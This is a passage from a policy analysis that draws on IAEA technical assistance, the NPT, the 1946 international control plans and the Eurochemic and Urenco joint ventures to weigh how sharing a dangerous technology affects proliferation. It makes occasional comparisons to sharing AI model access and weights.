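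Brown and Kaplow found that countries that received fuel-cycle help from the agency were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The difference was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

The same nuclear assistance can matter much more in some countries than in others. Models of yes-or-no outcomes generally treat assistance as a shift along an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat near zero and steeper in the middle. To use invented numbers, assistance that raises an ordinary country's chance of seeking weapons from 0.1% to 0.5% would raise the chance from 3% to about 13% in a country that already has enemies, industry and some interest in weapons. The ordinary country has few reasons to want a bomb, so making one easier to build changes little.

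Brown and Kaplow's data begin later than Fuhrmann's, so they don't include the starts of weapons programmes that began in the 1950s and 1960s. A country that seeks help from the agency may also seek it from other governments, and with few weapons programmes in the data, it can be hard to separate the effects of the two kinds of help in a regression.

### Which came first

The association might exist even if the agency's help never led any government to seek weapons. Member states propose the projects themselves, and a government that has secretly decided to build a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, because such help is useful for making weapons and looks innocent. A wider ambition to master nuclear technology could also lead a country to seek both the agency's help and weapons.

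Researchers can reduce this problem in two ways, and Miller used both when studying nuclear power. One is to study only decisions to start a weapons programme and exclude countries that already have one, so that help they request later cannot create the association. The other is a time lag, which compares a country's civilian nuclear activity in one year with its behaviour in a later one. For instance, a country's projects in 1980 would help predict whether it began to seek weapons in 1981.

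These methods make the simplest kind of reverse causation less likely, but they cannot rule out that a government sought assistance because it had already decided to pursue weapons. Weapons programmes are secret, and a leader may request training several years before the date historians later give for the programme's start. If a government decides in 1979, requests projects in 1980 and begins identifiable weapons work in 1983, the projects will appear to come first even with a three-year lag. A longer lag would catch more such cases, but it would also make any real effect of the assistance on the decision harder to detect.

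The association between nuclear assistance and weapons programmes matters whichever came first. If help comes first, the agency is making weapons programmes cheaper and therefore more attractive, which increases the number of attempts. It should then offer less fuel-cycle help to all members, or at least to those in dangerous regions. If the programme comes first, the agency is assisting countries that are already trying, which may increase their chance of success. It then needs better ways to screen requests, and might even treat a sudden interest in the fuel cycle as a warning. One weakness in the argument is that a country may request help that turns out to be of little use to its weapons designers. The statistics show that projects and programmes go together, but finding out what the projects contributed requires detailed histories.

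The small number of cases is again a problem. Miller counts only 17 countries that pursued weapons at any time from 1954 to 2009, and several of them had started before 1972, when Brown and Kaplow's data begin. The estimates therefore depend heavily on each start, however many country-years the data include. They could change noticeably if historians moved the date of one programme by a few years, or decided that one government had never really wanted a bomb.

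### Why nuclear power may be different

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Miller, who asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller counts a country as having a power programme if it has at least one power reactor operating or under construction. By 2009, 28 countries had started such a programme and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five countries started a power programme before pursuing weapons, and of these, only Argentina already had a reactor running when the pursuit began. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina wanted weapons at all.

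The table gives Miller's simple comparisons, before any correction for other differences between countries.

| Outcome | No power programme | Power programme |
|---|---|---|
| Country starts to pursue weapons in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Country that pursued weapons acquires them | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence underestimated the weapons programme | 51.5% of assessments | 14.8% of assessments |
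| US intelligence overestimated it | 15.2% of assessments | 48.1% of assessments |
| Country pursuing weapons faces US sanctions in a given year | 8.9% | 29% |

The top row is only weak evidence for Fuhrmann, because the 0.51% corresponds to about four starts in 780 country-years, and countries with power programmes are also richer and more industrial. Miller ran nine regressions, with three measures of a power programme and three sets of corrections. No estimate was statistically significant, and seven of the nine pointed towards fewer attempts. For the broadest measure, after correcting for wealth and industry, countries with power programmes had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons. In the same model, industrial countries had more than seven times the odds of others.

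Miller acknowledges that failing to find an effect proves little when both power programmes and weapons programmes are rare. The data are evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. The results are also sensitive to single cases. Without any corrections, the difference on the broadest measure is close to statistically significant, with a 9% probability that chance would produce one this large. Excluding Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began, raises that probability to 26%.

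Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that two political effects counteract this. First, power programmes attract attention, because they involve foreign suppliers and inspectors and spies know where to look. This fits the lower share of underestimates in the table, although US intelligence was not significantly more accurate about countries with power programmes, since it overestimated them much more often. Second, a country with a power programme has more to lose by seeking weapons, because suppliers could cut off fuel for its power stations. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working power programmes, but only 12 were making fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In Taiwan and South Korea, the threat of losing fuel contributed to decisions to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s.

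This suggests a way to reconcile Miller's results with those of Brown and Kaplow. Miller notes that losing the IAEA's technical aid or a cooperation agreement harms a country much less than losing the supplies for a large power industry. Engineers trained by the agency keep their skills after it stops paying, but a reactor needs new fuel, so its supplier keeps its leverage. By this reasoning, help is most likely to lower demand when the recipient comes to depend on it and cannot replace it. Hosted access to an AI model fits that description better than a copy of its weights.

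Miller's argument also has limits. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired weapons while they had nuclear power programmes. In each case, sanctions were absent, lifted for other political reasons or unlikely to end if the country complied. The threat to cut off nuclear supplies also depends on who controls the market. In 2017, American firms had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Miller thought it uncertain whether Russia and China would enforce the same conditions.

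Counting weapons also leaves out latent capability. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring a bomb, and 15 of them had power programmes. Miller argues that political pressure is one reason they stopped there, and that a country without weapons cannot start a nuclear war. This is a reasonable defence of the outcome in the nuclear case, but it applies less well to a technology whose civilian systems can do the harm themselves, without the separate, visible step of building a weapon.

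### The effect of the treaty

All of these comparisons cover a period when the IAEA and, from 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty already existed. They can show whether countries that received more help behaved differently from countries that received less, but not how many countries would have sought weapons if nobody had offered the bargain. Most of the bargain's benefit would come from dissuading those countries.

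Researchers have tried to estimate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on proliferation by comparing members with non-members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that of 13 such studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Kroenig's data showed a clear association, with members less likely to acquire weapons in every model that included the treaty.

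The essay argues that the question may have no statistical answer, even with accurate and plentiful data, because countries choose whether to join the treaty. A government that never wanted weapons loses nothing by signing and gains access to technology. Another government may want weapons but sign reluctantly, under pressure from its allies or to get the technology, and inspectors then hinder its weapons work. The treaty changes only the reluctant government's behaviour, but both appear in the data as members without weapons. Researchers cannot tell them apart by asking, because a government that wants a bomb will deny it. A fair test would assign membership at random, which has never happened.

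Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu came closest to solving the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In this sample, the annual probability of pursuing weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. CSIS regards this as the most credible estimate so far. An unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But the most important unmeasured difference is how much each government wanted weapons, which governments that want them have a strong reason to conceal.

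Neither this work nor Miller's repeats Brown and Kaplow's analysis of IAEA projects, so these later studies bear on that result only indirectly. They show that a different kind of nuclear programme had no clear effect, and that the treaty surrounding the projects may have had a large effect in the opposite direction.

### Supply and demand in the numbers

The evidence for a supply effect is strongest for help with the steps that countries find hardest. Kroenig's estimate of a more than fourfold effect among countries already trying to build weapons is imprecise and rests on three countries, but its direction agrees with what is known of how those countries built their weapons. For reactors and general training, the statistics conflict. In Miller's comparison of countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded (44%), as did three of the eight without one (38%).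 This sample is too small to settle the question, and classifying North Korea as having had a power programme changes the rates to 50% and about 29%.

Most of the studies do not find that peaceful nuclear assistance by itself makes countries less interested in weapons. Fuhrmann found more attempts to acquire weapons among recipients, Brown and Kaplow found more among countries with fuel-cycle projects, and Miller found no clear difference for countries with power programmes. Kroenig, by contrast, found that countries receiving reactor assistance were less likely to acquire weapons, but this result cannot show whether fewer countries tried or fewer succeeded. The obligations and penalties that come with assistance may, however, reduce attempts.

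A rough calculation shows how the two demand effects could interact. Fuhrmann and Lupu put the annual chance of pursuit at 1.14% for treaty members and 6.65% for countries outside the treaty. If a high level of fuel-cycle help multiplied the members' chance by five, a figure assumed here only for illustration, it would rise to 5.7%, not far below the chance for non-members. Both findings could therefore be true at once. The bargain could greatly reduce the number of attempts among the many members that receive little fuel-cycle help, while the help cancels most of that benefit among the few that receive a lot.

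Whether an agency should withhold such help depends on how many reluctant countries would have stayed outside the treaty without it, which none of these researchers has estimated. If fuel-cycle projects persuaded those countries to accept inspections, ending the projects would have done more harm than good. If the countries would have joined for help with medicine and farming, or because their allies insisted, the agency took on the added risk without any benefit.

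## Case histories of the International Atomic Energy Agency's assistance and training

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. This dual role goes back to US President Dwight Eisenhower, who proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. His policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology became known as Atoms for Peace. Fischer, who took part in the negotiations over the agency's statute and worked at the agency until 1981, recalled in an agency publication that almost all information about the technology was still secret. The offer was therefore very valuable to other countries. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how diplomats turned the proposal into the statute, which 81 nations approved in October 1956. The agency opened the following year.

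Under the statute, a country that accepted help had to promise to use it peacefully and to allow safeguards on it. But it did not have to renounce nuclear weapons, and the safeguards covered only particular plants or supplies of fuel. After France acquired the bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, more governments came to think these conditions were inadequate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

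The agency never made its own assistance depend on these promises. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the agency's technical cooperation programme in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). GAO found that the programme spent about $24.6 million on India, Israel and Pakistan from 1997 to 2007, although none of them had joined the treaty. In 2007, 7% of the programme's money went to states and territories with no agreement placing all their nuclear material under safeguards. States and territories without an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and a better chance of finding secret work, received 46%.

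The countries that paid for the assistance saw it as a way to win support for inspections. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1997) cites a State Department document that called it the "price tag" for safeguards. Representatives of Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Pakistan and South Africa told the auditors that their countries took part in the agency mainly to receive technical assistance. An American official in Vienna thought that India and Pakistan would probably leave if the agency cut this assistance severely. This is some evidence that the bargain worked, but governments that receive aid have a reason to exaggerate what they would do without it. India's representative gave this answer too, although India had not requested any assistance since 1979.

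The double mandate also made it awkward to withdraw help from a member that broke the rules. In September 2005 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The agency did not restrict its projects in Iran until February 2007, after the UN Security Council passed a resolution. Agency staff told GAO that they had no power to cut off a member themselves, and the head of the programme said that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in it. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals have sometimes made the agency slower to adopt better inspection tools, and that it is unclear whether assistance, inspection or safety should come first.

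### What the agency supplied

From 1958 to 1996 the agency provided about $800 million in equipment, expert advice and training. In the mid-1990s, GAO put the average cost of a project at about $60,000, which buys very little nuclear technology. Most of the work had no obvious military use. In 2007, 28% of the money went to human health and 13% to food and agriculture, for purposes such as radiotherapy and the control of tsetse flies. Nuclear power received 3.6%. Nuclear fuel and materials was one of four small categories that together received 0.8%, or about $750,000. Those four categories, nuclear power and radioactive waste, which is also part of the fuel cycle in the broad sense, together received about 12%.

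By 1976 the agency had given assistance to 98 countries, but only 16 of them had received more than $1 million. Fischer explains that the least developed countries often lacked the scientists and laboratories to use nuclear techniques, so most of the help went to countries that had already made progress. Brazil, Pakistan, Romania and Iran were among the leading recipients from 1986 to 1995. When help goes mainly to countries that can absorb the technology, it will tend to go to those with the most latent capability, even if nobody intends this.

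Training may matter more than the small budgets suggest, because it can pass on tacit knowledge. By the late 2000s about 1,600 people a year received fellowships to study nuclear subjects abroad. In 2007 the agency approved 12 fellows and scientific visitors from Iran and 36 from Syria. Many fellows studied harmless subjects such as insects or soil, but the agency had no systematic way of finding out what fellows did afterwards. In early 2011 it launched an online system for keeping in touch with them. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Aloise 2011), GAO's testimony to a congressional committee, noted that the system relied on former fellows to report where they were and what they were doing. Someone who had joined a weapons programme would presumably not do so.

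In 1977 the agency decided to stop giving sensitive assistance. Twenty years later its Director General told GAO that it would not help with enrichment or reprocessing, the kinds of help that Kroenig found had a large effect on the spread of weapons. The rule GAO described in 2009 is closer to a condition than a ban, because the agency applies safeguards to anything it provides in four sensitive areas, including enrichment and reprocessing. Scientists at US national laboratories thought the four areas were too narrow, because experience with ordinary civilian reactors can help a country that wants weapons.

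### Help that may have reached weapons programmes

Brown and Kaplow, whose regressions linked fuel-cycle projects to weapons programmes, also describe cases in which the agency's help reportedly served those programmes. They report that the agency helped Pakistan and North Korea explore for uranium and that Syria used agency projects to make contact with suppliers. Their account comes partly from interviews with former officials, who may know things that nobody wrote down but were recalling events from years earlier. Some may also have had their own views about whether the agency should have given this help.

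A government that mines its own uranium can avoid the promise of peaceful use that foreign suppliers usually require. Uranium exploration still looks innocent, because any country that plans to build power stations might want its own supply.

North Korea is the better documented of the two uranium cases. GAO confirms that the agency ran uranium prospecting and exploration projects there. Senator Jesse Helms complained about them to the US president in March 1994, and the assistance ended when North Korea left the agency that June. The projects' results are much less clear. GAO's auditors read the files of four completed or cancelled projects, including one in North Korea, and found no information on results in any of them. North Korea might have found the same uranium without help, perhaps a few years later.

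The evidence on Pakistan is weaker. The Pakistani projects that GAO describes from 1997 to 2007 were on subjects such as fruit flies, nuclear medicine and safety, so they do not confirm the account of uranium exploration, which may refer to earlier years. Even if the agency helped Pakistan find uranium, China's help with enrichment was probably far more important. Pakistan also had influence within the agency. Munir Ahmad Khan, who headed its Atomic Energy Commission, chaired the Board of Governors in 1986 and 1987, when Pakistan was trying to build a bomb. Khan later suggested that the agency commission Fischer's history and sat on its advisory committee, which is a reason not to expect the book to dwell on cases like Pakistan's.

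The claim about Syria is the hardest to check, because a project file may list equipment and training but is unlikely to record the contacts a Syrian official made through the project and used later. GAO reports that Syria received about $14.5 million in assistance from 1997 to 2007, which gave it many opportunities to make such contacts. In 2008 the agency was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a reactor while also considering Syria's request for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant. The United States and several other countries said approval would be wholly inappropriate while Syria was not cooperating fully with the investigation. The Director General replied that it would be wrong to block a project because of unverified claims, and the board approved it that November. After receiving assurances that the agency would monitor the project closely, the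 United States did not try to stop it.

GAO reported that by 1997 the IAEA had spent about $906,000 on three recently completed projects for Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr and had budgeted another $1.3 million for three more. These projects dealt largely with safety, regulation and planning. A former director of the Central Intelligence Agency told a Senate committee that running the reactor would give Iranians expertise relevant to weapons. The IAEA's share was small compared with the $800 million Iran had agreed to pay Russia to resume construction, and people living near a reactor have good reason to want competent safety inspectors. Still, the IAEA itself thought it had made a valuable contribution to the infrastructure for Iran's nuclear power programme.

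In 2007 the State Department told Congress that three of the Bushehr projects involved technology that responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, would refuse to transfer directly to Iran. Iran could therefore obtain through the IAEA what many IAEA members would not have sold it. The same could happen with AI if a country that restricts exports of chips or model weights also contributes to a shared pool.

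Iraq belonged to the agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's assistance to Iraq included a project that used nuclear techniques to improve soil fertility. Agency training could have helped individual Iraqi specialists, but it could not have supplied most of the workforce. Fischer reports an unofficial French estimate that the programme employed about 20,000 people at more than 30 sites. Membership may have been more useful to Iraq as cover, because a country that belongs to the agency and opens its declared reactors to inspectors has an innocent explanation for training nuclear engineers.

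### How projects were reviewed

When GAO examined the programme in 1997, almost nobody was systematically checking projects for proliferation risks. US officials looked at a few in countries that worried them, and generally could not remember whether they had objected to any in recent years. Some accounts say that until 2005 the agency's safeguards staff examined projects only after approval. GAO instead says that they began regularly reviewing both proposals and purchases for projects under way in 2004. The earlier practice was not quite as lax as those accounts suggest. In 1997 the staff who ran the assistance programme said that they consulted the safeguards department about projects that might transfer nuclear material, although the safeguards staff confirmed that they did not review every project.

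GAO could not judge whether the new reviews worked. The IAEA kept the results confidential, even from member governments, and would not tell GAO how many proposals had caused concern.

The US government began its own reviews after the 1997 audit. From 1998 to 2006, the Department of Energy and its laboratories examined 1,565 proposals, but they had only the title for 1,519 of them (97%) and some further information for the other 46. The IAEA treated proposals as confidential between itself and the country that made them, so other members had no formal way to see the details while a project could still be changed easily.

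The reviewers found 43 proposals that carried some potential risk or that they could not assess without more information. The agency approved at least 34 of these and rejected four, and GAO did not determine what happened to the other five. Some of the concerns may have been slight, and others may have disappeared once someone saw the details, so these figures do not show that the agency knowingly approved 34 dangerous projects. They also do not show that the other 1,522 proposals were safe, because a title can leave out important information.

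In 2006 Iran asked the agency for help under the title "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The reactor, near the town of Arak, was of a type that can produce plutonium for weapons, although Iran said it would make medical isotopes. The agency's staff backed the request, and the board refused it only after the United States and other members objected. The refusal shows that governments could stop a project when they knew what it was. But Iran's nuclear programme was already under intense scrutiny, and a similar request from a country that nobody suspected might well have been approved.

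The laboratories' warnings also did not necessarily lead to action. The State Department could show the auditors how it had responded to them only in the case of Arak. Officials said that other records existed but they could not retrieve them. A reorganisation in 2005 had cut the staff working on the agency and the treaty from 14 to five.

The State Department argued that nobody had shown that any project in Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria had contributed to weapons of mass destruction. GAO replied that with so little information the department could not be confident that none had. GAO is right that the absence of evidence proves little, since hardly anyone had looked for it. In 1997 GAO had reviewed 40 reports by the IAEA's evaluation staff and found that most did not assess what the projects had achieved. More than half only listed a country's projects. Because the IAEA seldom recorded whether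 projects had achieved their intended results, it was unlikely to discover that one had helped a weapons programme. The missing information is as much a problem for critics of the assistance, who need evidence that a project made a difference to weapons development as well as evidence that it took place.

Aloise testified that by 2011 the agency had begun to send members descriptions of proposals five weeks before the board's decision instead of two. An official at the Department of Energy welcomed the extra time but said that the information was no more useful than before and generally not enough to judge the risk.

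### When cooperation weakens a weapons programme

Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that foreign help can make a country less able to build a bomb. Suppliers often fail to pass on tacit knowledge. A government also has to persuade talented scientists to spend years on a secret project that much of the world condemns, which is harder when training abroad has given them other choices. Hymans thinks most critics of Atoms for Peace overlook these scientists when they assume that the recipient gets whatever a supplier gives.

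Hymans uses the economist Albert Hirschman's theory that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit), argue for change (voice) or stay and go along with it (loyalty). A physicist who has studied in another country and knows people there can find a job abroad more easily, which makes exit more attractive and strengthens the physicist's position in an argument with the government at home. A weapons programme needs loyalty, so foreign contacts can weaken the programme even while they improve its scientists' skills.

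Hymans tested whether foreign nuclear help reliably leads to weapons by studying Yugoslavia under its communist leader Josip Broz Tito. Yugoslavia was a good test because it received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states when suppliers imposed few controls. Hymans concludes that the nuclear programme's international ties made its scientists more likely to resist the regime or leave, which hastened the programme's collapse.

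Yugoslavia is a counterexample to the view that civilian help always brings a country closer to a bomb, but it is only one country. Its weapons programme might also have failed without foreign help, perhaps sooner. The mechanism depends on scientists being able to emigrate or disagree with their superiors without severe punishment, and North Korean scientists presumably had much less freedom to do either. Hymans accepts that Atoms for Peace increased the weapons capacity of some states, and claims only that it held back others. Much of the help Yugoslavia received came directly from other governments, so the case is better evidence about cooperation in general than about the IAEA.

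A few countries gave up weapons work, or what looked like it, while receiving the agency's help. Argentina and Brazil had nuclear activities outside full safeguards for many years, but by the mid-1990s both had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. They told GAO that technical assistance was their main reason for taking part in the agency. Egypt received more assistance than any other country between 1958 and 1996 and has never built a bomb. These cases show that a country can receive assistance without going on to build weapons, but not that assistance persuaded anyone to stop. Argentina and Brazil had received help for years before they accepted full safeguards, and their rivalry probably mattered more than projects costing tens of thousands of dollars.

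South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It told the agency that inspectors could go anywhere at any time, within reason. The head of its Atomic Energy Corporation told Fischer that the government wanted to avoid the confrontational inspections that Iraq was facing. The prospect of tougher inspections, rather than the offer of help, seems to have encouraged this openness.

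### What inspection found

By 1997 the agency knew of three countries that had secretly broken their safeguards obligations, but its inspectors had uncovered only one of them without help. Romania's post-communist government told the agency that its predecessor had produced a small amount of plutonium without declaring it. Inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but their routine inspections covered only four of its 85 buildings. National intelligence services apparently missed the scale of Iraq's programme too. Under the rules of the time, inspectors checked only the material that a country had declared, and Fischer thought it most unlikely that any country with full safeguards had diverted a significant quantity of it.

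The agency did better in North Korea, where it detected a violation, the only one Roberts credits it with detecting among the cases he considers. In the early 1990s, laboratory analysis of samples gave inspectors reason to doubt North Korea's account of the plutonium it had made. North Korea then refused them the access they needed, and in March 1994 the agency's board referred the matter to the Security Council. Western members and Russia wanted a resolution threatening sanctions, but China objected. Other governments therefore had a warning from inspections more than 12 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but the warning was not enough to bring agreement on a response.

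The assistance that has to be weighed against these discoveries was small and mostly harmless, and its contribution to any weapon remains unproven. If it kept developing countries in the agency, then the agency gave up little to obtain inspections in most of the world. Safeguards had obvious gaps before 1991, but they at least forced a country that wanted a bomb to build secret plants instead of using its declared ones.

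The agency could probably have gained this benefit without offering much help with the fuel cycle. Of the roughly 90 countries receiving assistance in the mid-1990s, 74 had no working nuclear power plant, and in 2007 the programme spent more than three times as much on health and farming as on nuclear power, fuel and waste combined. Few of these countries can have joined for reactor or fuel projects. Some might still have objected on principle, because the treaty promises its members access to peaceful technology and many developing countries resent rules that treat some of them as less trustworthy than others. But the American official who expected India and Pakistan to leave was talking about a severe cut to all assistance, not the loss of a few sensitive projects.

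The agency also did little to use the assistance as leverage. After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was discovered, the agency developed the additional protocol so that inspectors could look for undeclared work. American and agency officials said that every country should adopt it. The United States asked the agency to consider whether countries had done so when it distributed aid, but agency officials said they could not unless the member states agreed. Many member states received aid and stood to lose it if they agreed.

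## Case histories of jointly owned nuclear plants and fuel banks

The IAEA mostly supports nuclear programmes run by individual countries. Governments have also planned, and sometimes built, jointly owned plants, which could reduce the number of countries that need their own. Partners learned very different amounts from these ventures, so the ventures offer some evidence about when a shared plant spreads capability.

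### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 US Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee to study how the world could control atomic energy. Its chairmen were Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its plan, which they finished in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan as the most detailed American proposal of the period.

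The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed inspection would not be enough. It proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw materials for nuclear fuel and run every activity with military uses. States would shut down their own dangerous plants but could still do peaceful research and run power stations, with fuel and a licence from the Authority.

The argument for a single owner is that it makes violations easier to prove. If states may run dangerous plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds one must work out whether its operators are secretly diverting material, and most of what they do will have an innocent explanation. If only the Authority may run such plants, any national plant is a violation, whatever its operators say it is for. Later calls for an international monopoly on advanced AI use much the same argument.

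The licensed power stations were a weak point. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible. Like Stafford and Trager's model of a pact between rivals, the plan depended on separating safe technology from dangerous technology, but the two could not be separated as cleanly as its designers thought.

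The report also proposed distributing the Authority's own plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would hold them all if the Authority or the UN collapsed. This would have made it safer for any one state to join, but it would also have put dangerous plants in countries that had none. If the Authority had then broken up, each host government could have seized the plants on its territory. The Authority's laboratories would have studied both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy, and scientists from many countries could have taken that knowledge home.

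How much harm sharing the technology in the late 1940s would have done depends on how long the American monopoly would have lasted anyway. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost five years later. Sharing could therefore have brought the Soviet bomb forward by only a few years, but it could have made a much larger difference to countries that had no programme of their own.

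### Why the 1946 plans failed

The financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised plan in June 1946. Baruch wanted violators to be punished swiftly, without members of the Security Council being able to veto the punishment. The revision also left mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's inspection or licence, which brought back some of the inspection problem the original plan had tried to avoid.

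A few days later, the diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet Union's reply, a plan to ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. States would have punished violations under their own laws, and the veto would have remained.

Each plan required the other side to take the greater risk at the start. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its resources to a survey, while the United States could have pulled out partway without giving up much. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its bombs almost at once. The demand for a survey is an early example of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which inspection reveals secrets a rival could exploit.

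In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even if some of the obstacles had been removed. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and continued their weapons programmes during the talks. By mid-1946 American officials had given up hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. Soviet officials also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme, though their motives are less certain because historians know less about the Soviet side.

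Because nobody built the Authority, its history cannot show how much knowledge a joint owner would spread. Three European companies provide better evidence.

### Eurochemic

Eurochemic was a company that reprocessed used reactor fuel so that the uranium and plutonium in it could go into new fuel. In the late 1950s Britain and France had the only reprocessing plants in western Europe, and according to a history of the company on the Eurochemic website, both were modest.

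On 20 December 1957, thirteen governments signed the convention that created Eurochemic, and it took effect on 27 July 1959, according to the company's *Activity Report 1981* (1982). The partners were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. According to the company's website, however, Spain did not join until 1959.

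Eurochemic aimed to spread knowledge, and its formal purposes included training specialists, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*. Its plant at Mol in Belgium reprocessed fuel from 1966 until the mid-1970s. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* (2019), which summarises a history published in 1996, credits the company with a valuable contribution to nuclear chemistry, "particularly as a training ground for specialists". But the company failed to unite its members behind a common industrial policy.

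The training may have contributed to that failure. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by an independent group of experts, is the most detailed official assessment of these ventures. It notes that Eurochemic's members joined partly to gain expertise and that nothing prevented them from developing the technology separately. National chemical companies preferred to run their own experiments with government help. Larger national plants then competed with Eurochemic, which had in effect helped to train some of its competitors. In 1971, British, French and German reprocessors formed a cartel to divide the European market. Belgium agreed in principle in 1978 to take over the plant, but never restarted it and decided in 1985 to close it permanently.

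This is the clearest case of a joint venture that increased its members' latent capability, but little proliferation followed. France had already tested a bomb in 1960, and none of the other 12 partners has acquired one. By 2005 France was the only one of the 13 with a commercial reprocessing plant. The 2005 report attributes the slow growth of reprocessing mainly to economics, because uranium was plentiful and countries were building fewer reactors than they had expected.

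But Eurochemic was an easy test, because nine of the partners belonged to NATO and some of them might have felt less need for a bomb under American protection. Fuhrmann's findings about threatened countries suggest that the same training could have had very different results in a region with fewer alliances. The official histories report no diversion, but they would not necessarily record what engineers did with their knowledge after they left.

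### Urenco and the Khan theft

Urenco enriches uranium for reactor fuel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created it in the early 1970s under the Treaty of Almelo. All three had already invested heavily in centrifuges, the machines that do the enrichment. They expected cooperation to make them more competitive, since a plant that served only one country's power stations would be too expensive.

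The governments also thought joint ownership would prevent proliferation. An enrichment plant in Germany would have alarmed many people, so the first German-owned capacity was in the Netherlands, in a plant that the Dutch co-owned and an international team ran. A committee of the three governments controlled security, the choice of customers and any transfer of technology to outsiders, but left commercial decisions to the company. Each of the three countries had equal access to advances in centrifuge technology.

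In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor in Urenco's supply chain, stole centrifuge designs that Pakistan used to start enriching uranium. Acton reports in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology illicitly acquired from Urenco, and that Brazil and India may too. Pakistan passed enrichment technology on to others, so a single theft could supply several countries.

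Acton counts 14 states that operate enrichment plants. Five of them (the three Urenco partners, the United States and France) use Urenco's technology lawfully. Of the other nine, at least three and perhaps five use technology taken from Urenco without permission. But having this technology did not make enrichment easy. Acton estimates that even with stolen information, a meaningful enrichment programme costs at least a few hundred million dollars. Pakistan also relied on Chinese help with enrichment, which suggests that it still lacked some tacit knowledge it needed.

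Multinational ownership alone does not explain the theft. The Netherlands had been developing centrifuges before it joined Urenco, so a purely Dutch programme that used the same contractor, with the same poor security, could have lost designs in the same way. Pakistan was not a partner, and none of the partners gave it the designs, so by the definitions used here the theft was leakage rather than diversion by a member.

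The partnership may still have made the theft more valuable. Because the partners had equal access to new developments, one country could hold another's designs, and a thief in the Netherlands might have been able to reach British or German work as well as Dutch. Suppose each of three countries has a 10% chance of losing its secrets over some period. The chance that at least one loses them is 27% whether they work separately or together, but if they share everything, a thief may get all three countries' designs instead of one.

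Joint oversight also failed to prevent the theft, although the governments had given their committee authority over security. The partners could watch one another's plants closely and still miss what a contractor's employee was doing. Such scrutiny is better suited to stopping a member government from misusing a plant than to stopping one person from copying documents.

### Division of labour and black boxes

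Urenco became harder for any one partner to copy after it reorganised in 1993. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, each partner could design and manufacture centrifuges and build and run a plant. The company then concentrated plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands, and centrifuge research and development in Germany.

A Urenco partner can leave the treaty with a year's notice and could keep its existing plant running, but the IAEA's experts thought it would struggle to make new centrifuges or rebuild its research. The partners still have a good deal of latent capability, but each now depends more on the others. Urenco made this change about two decades after Khan's theft, and the expert report does not present it as a response to the theft.

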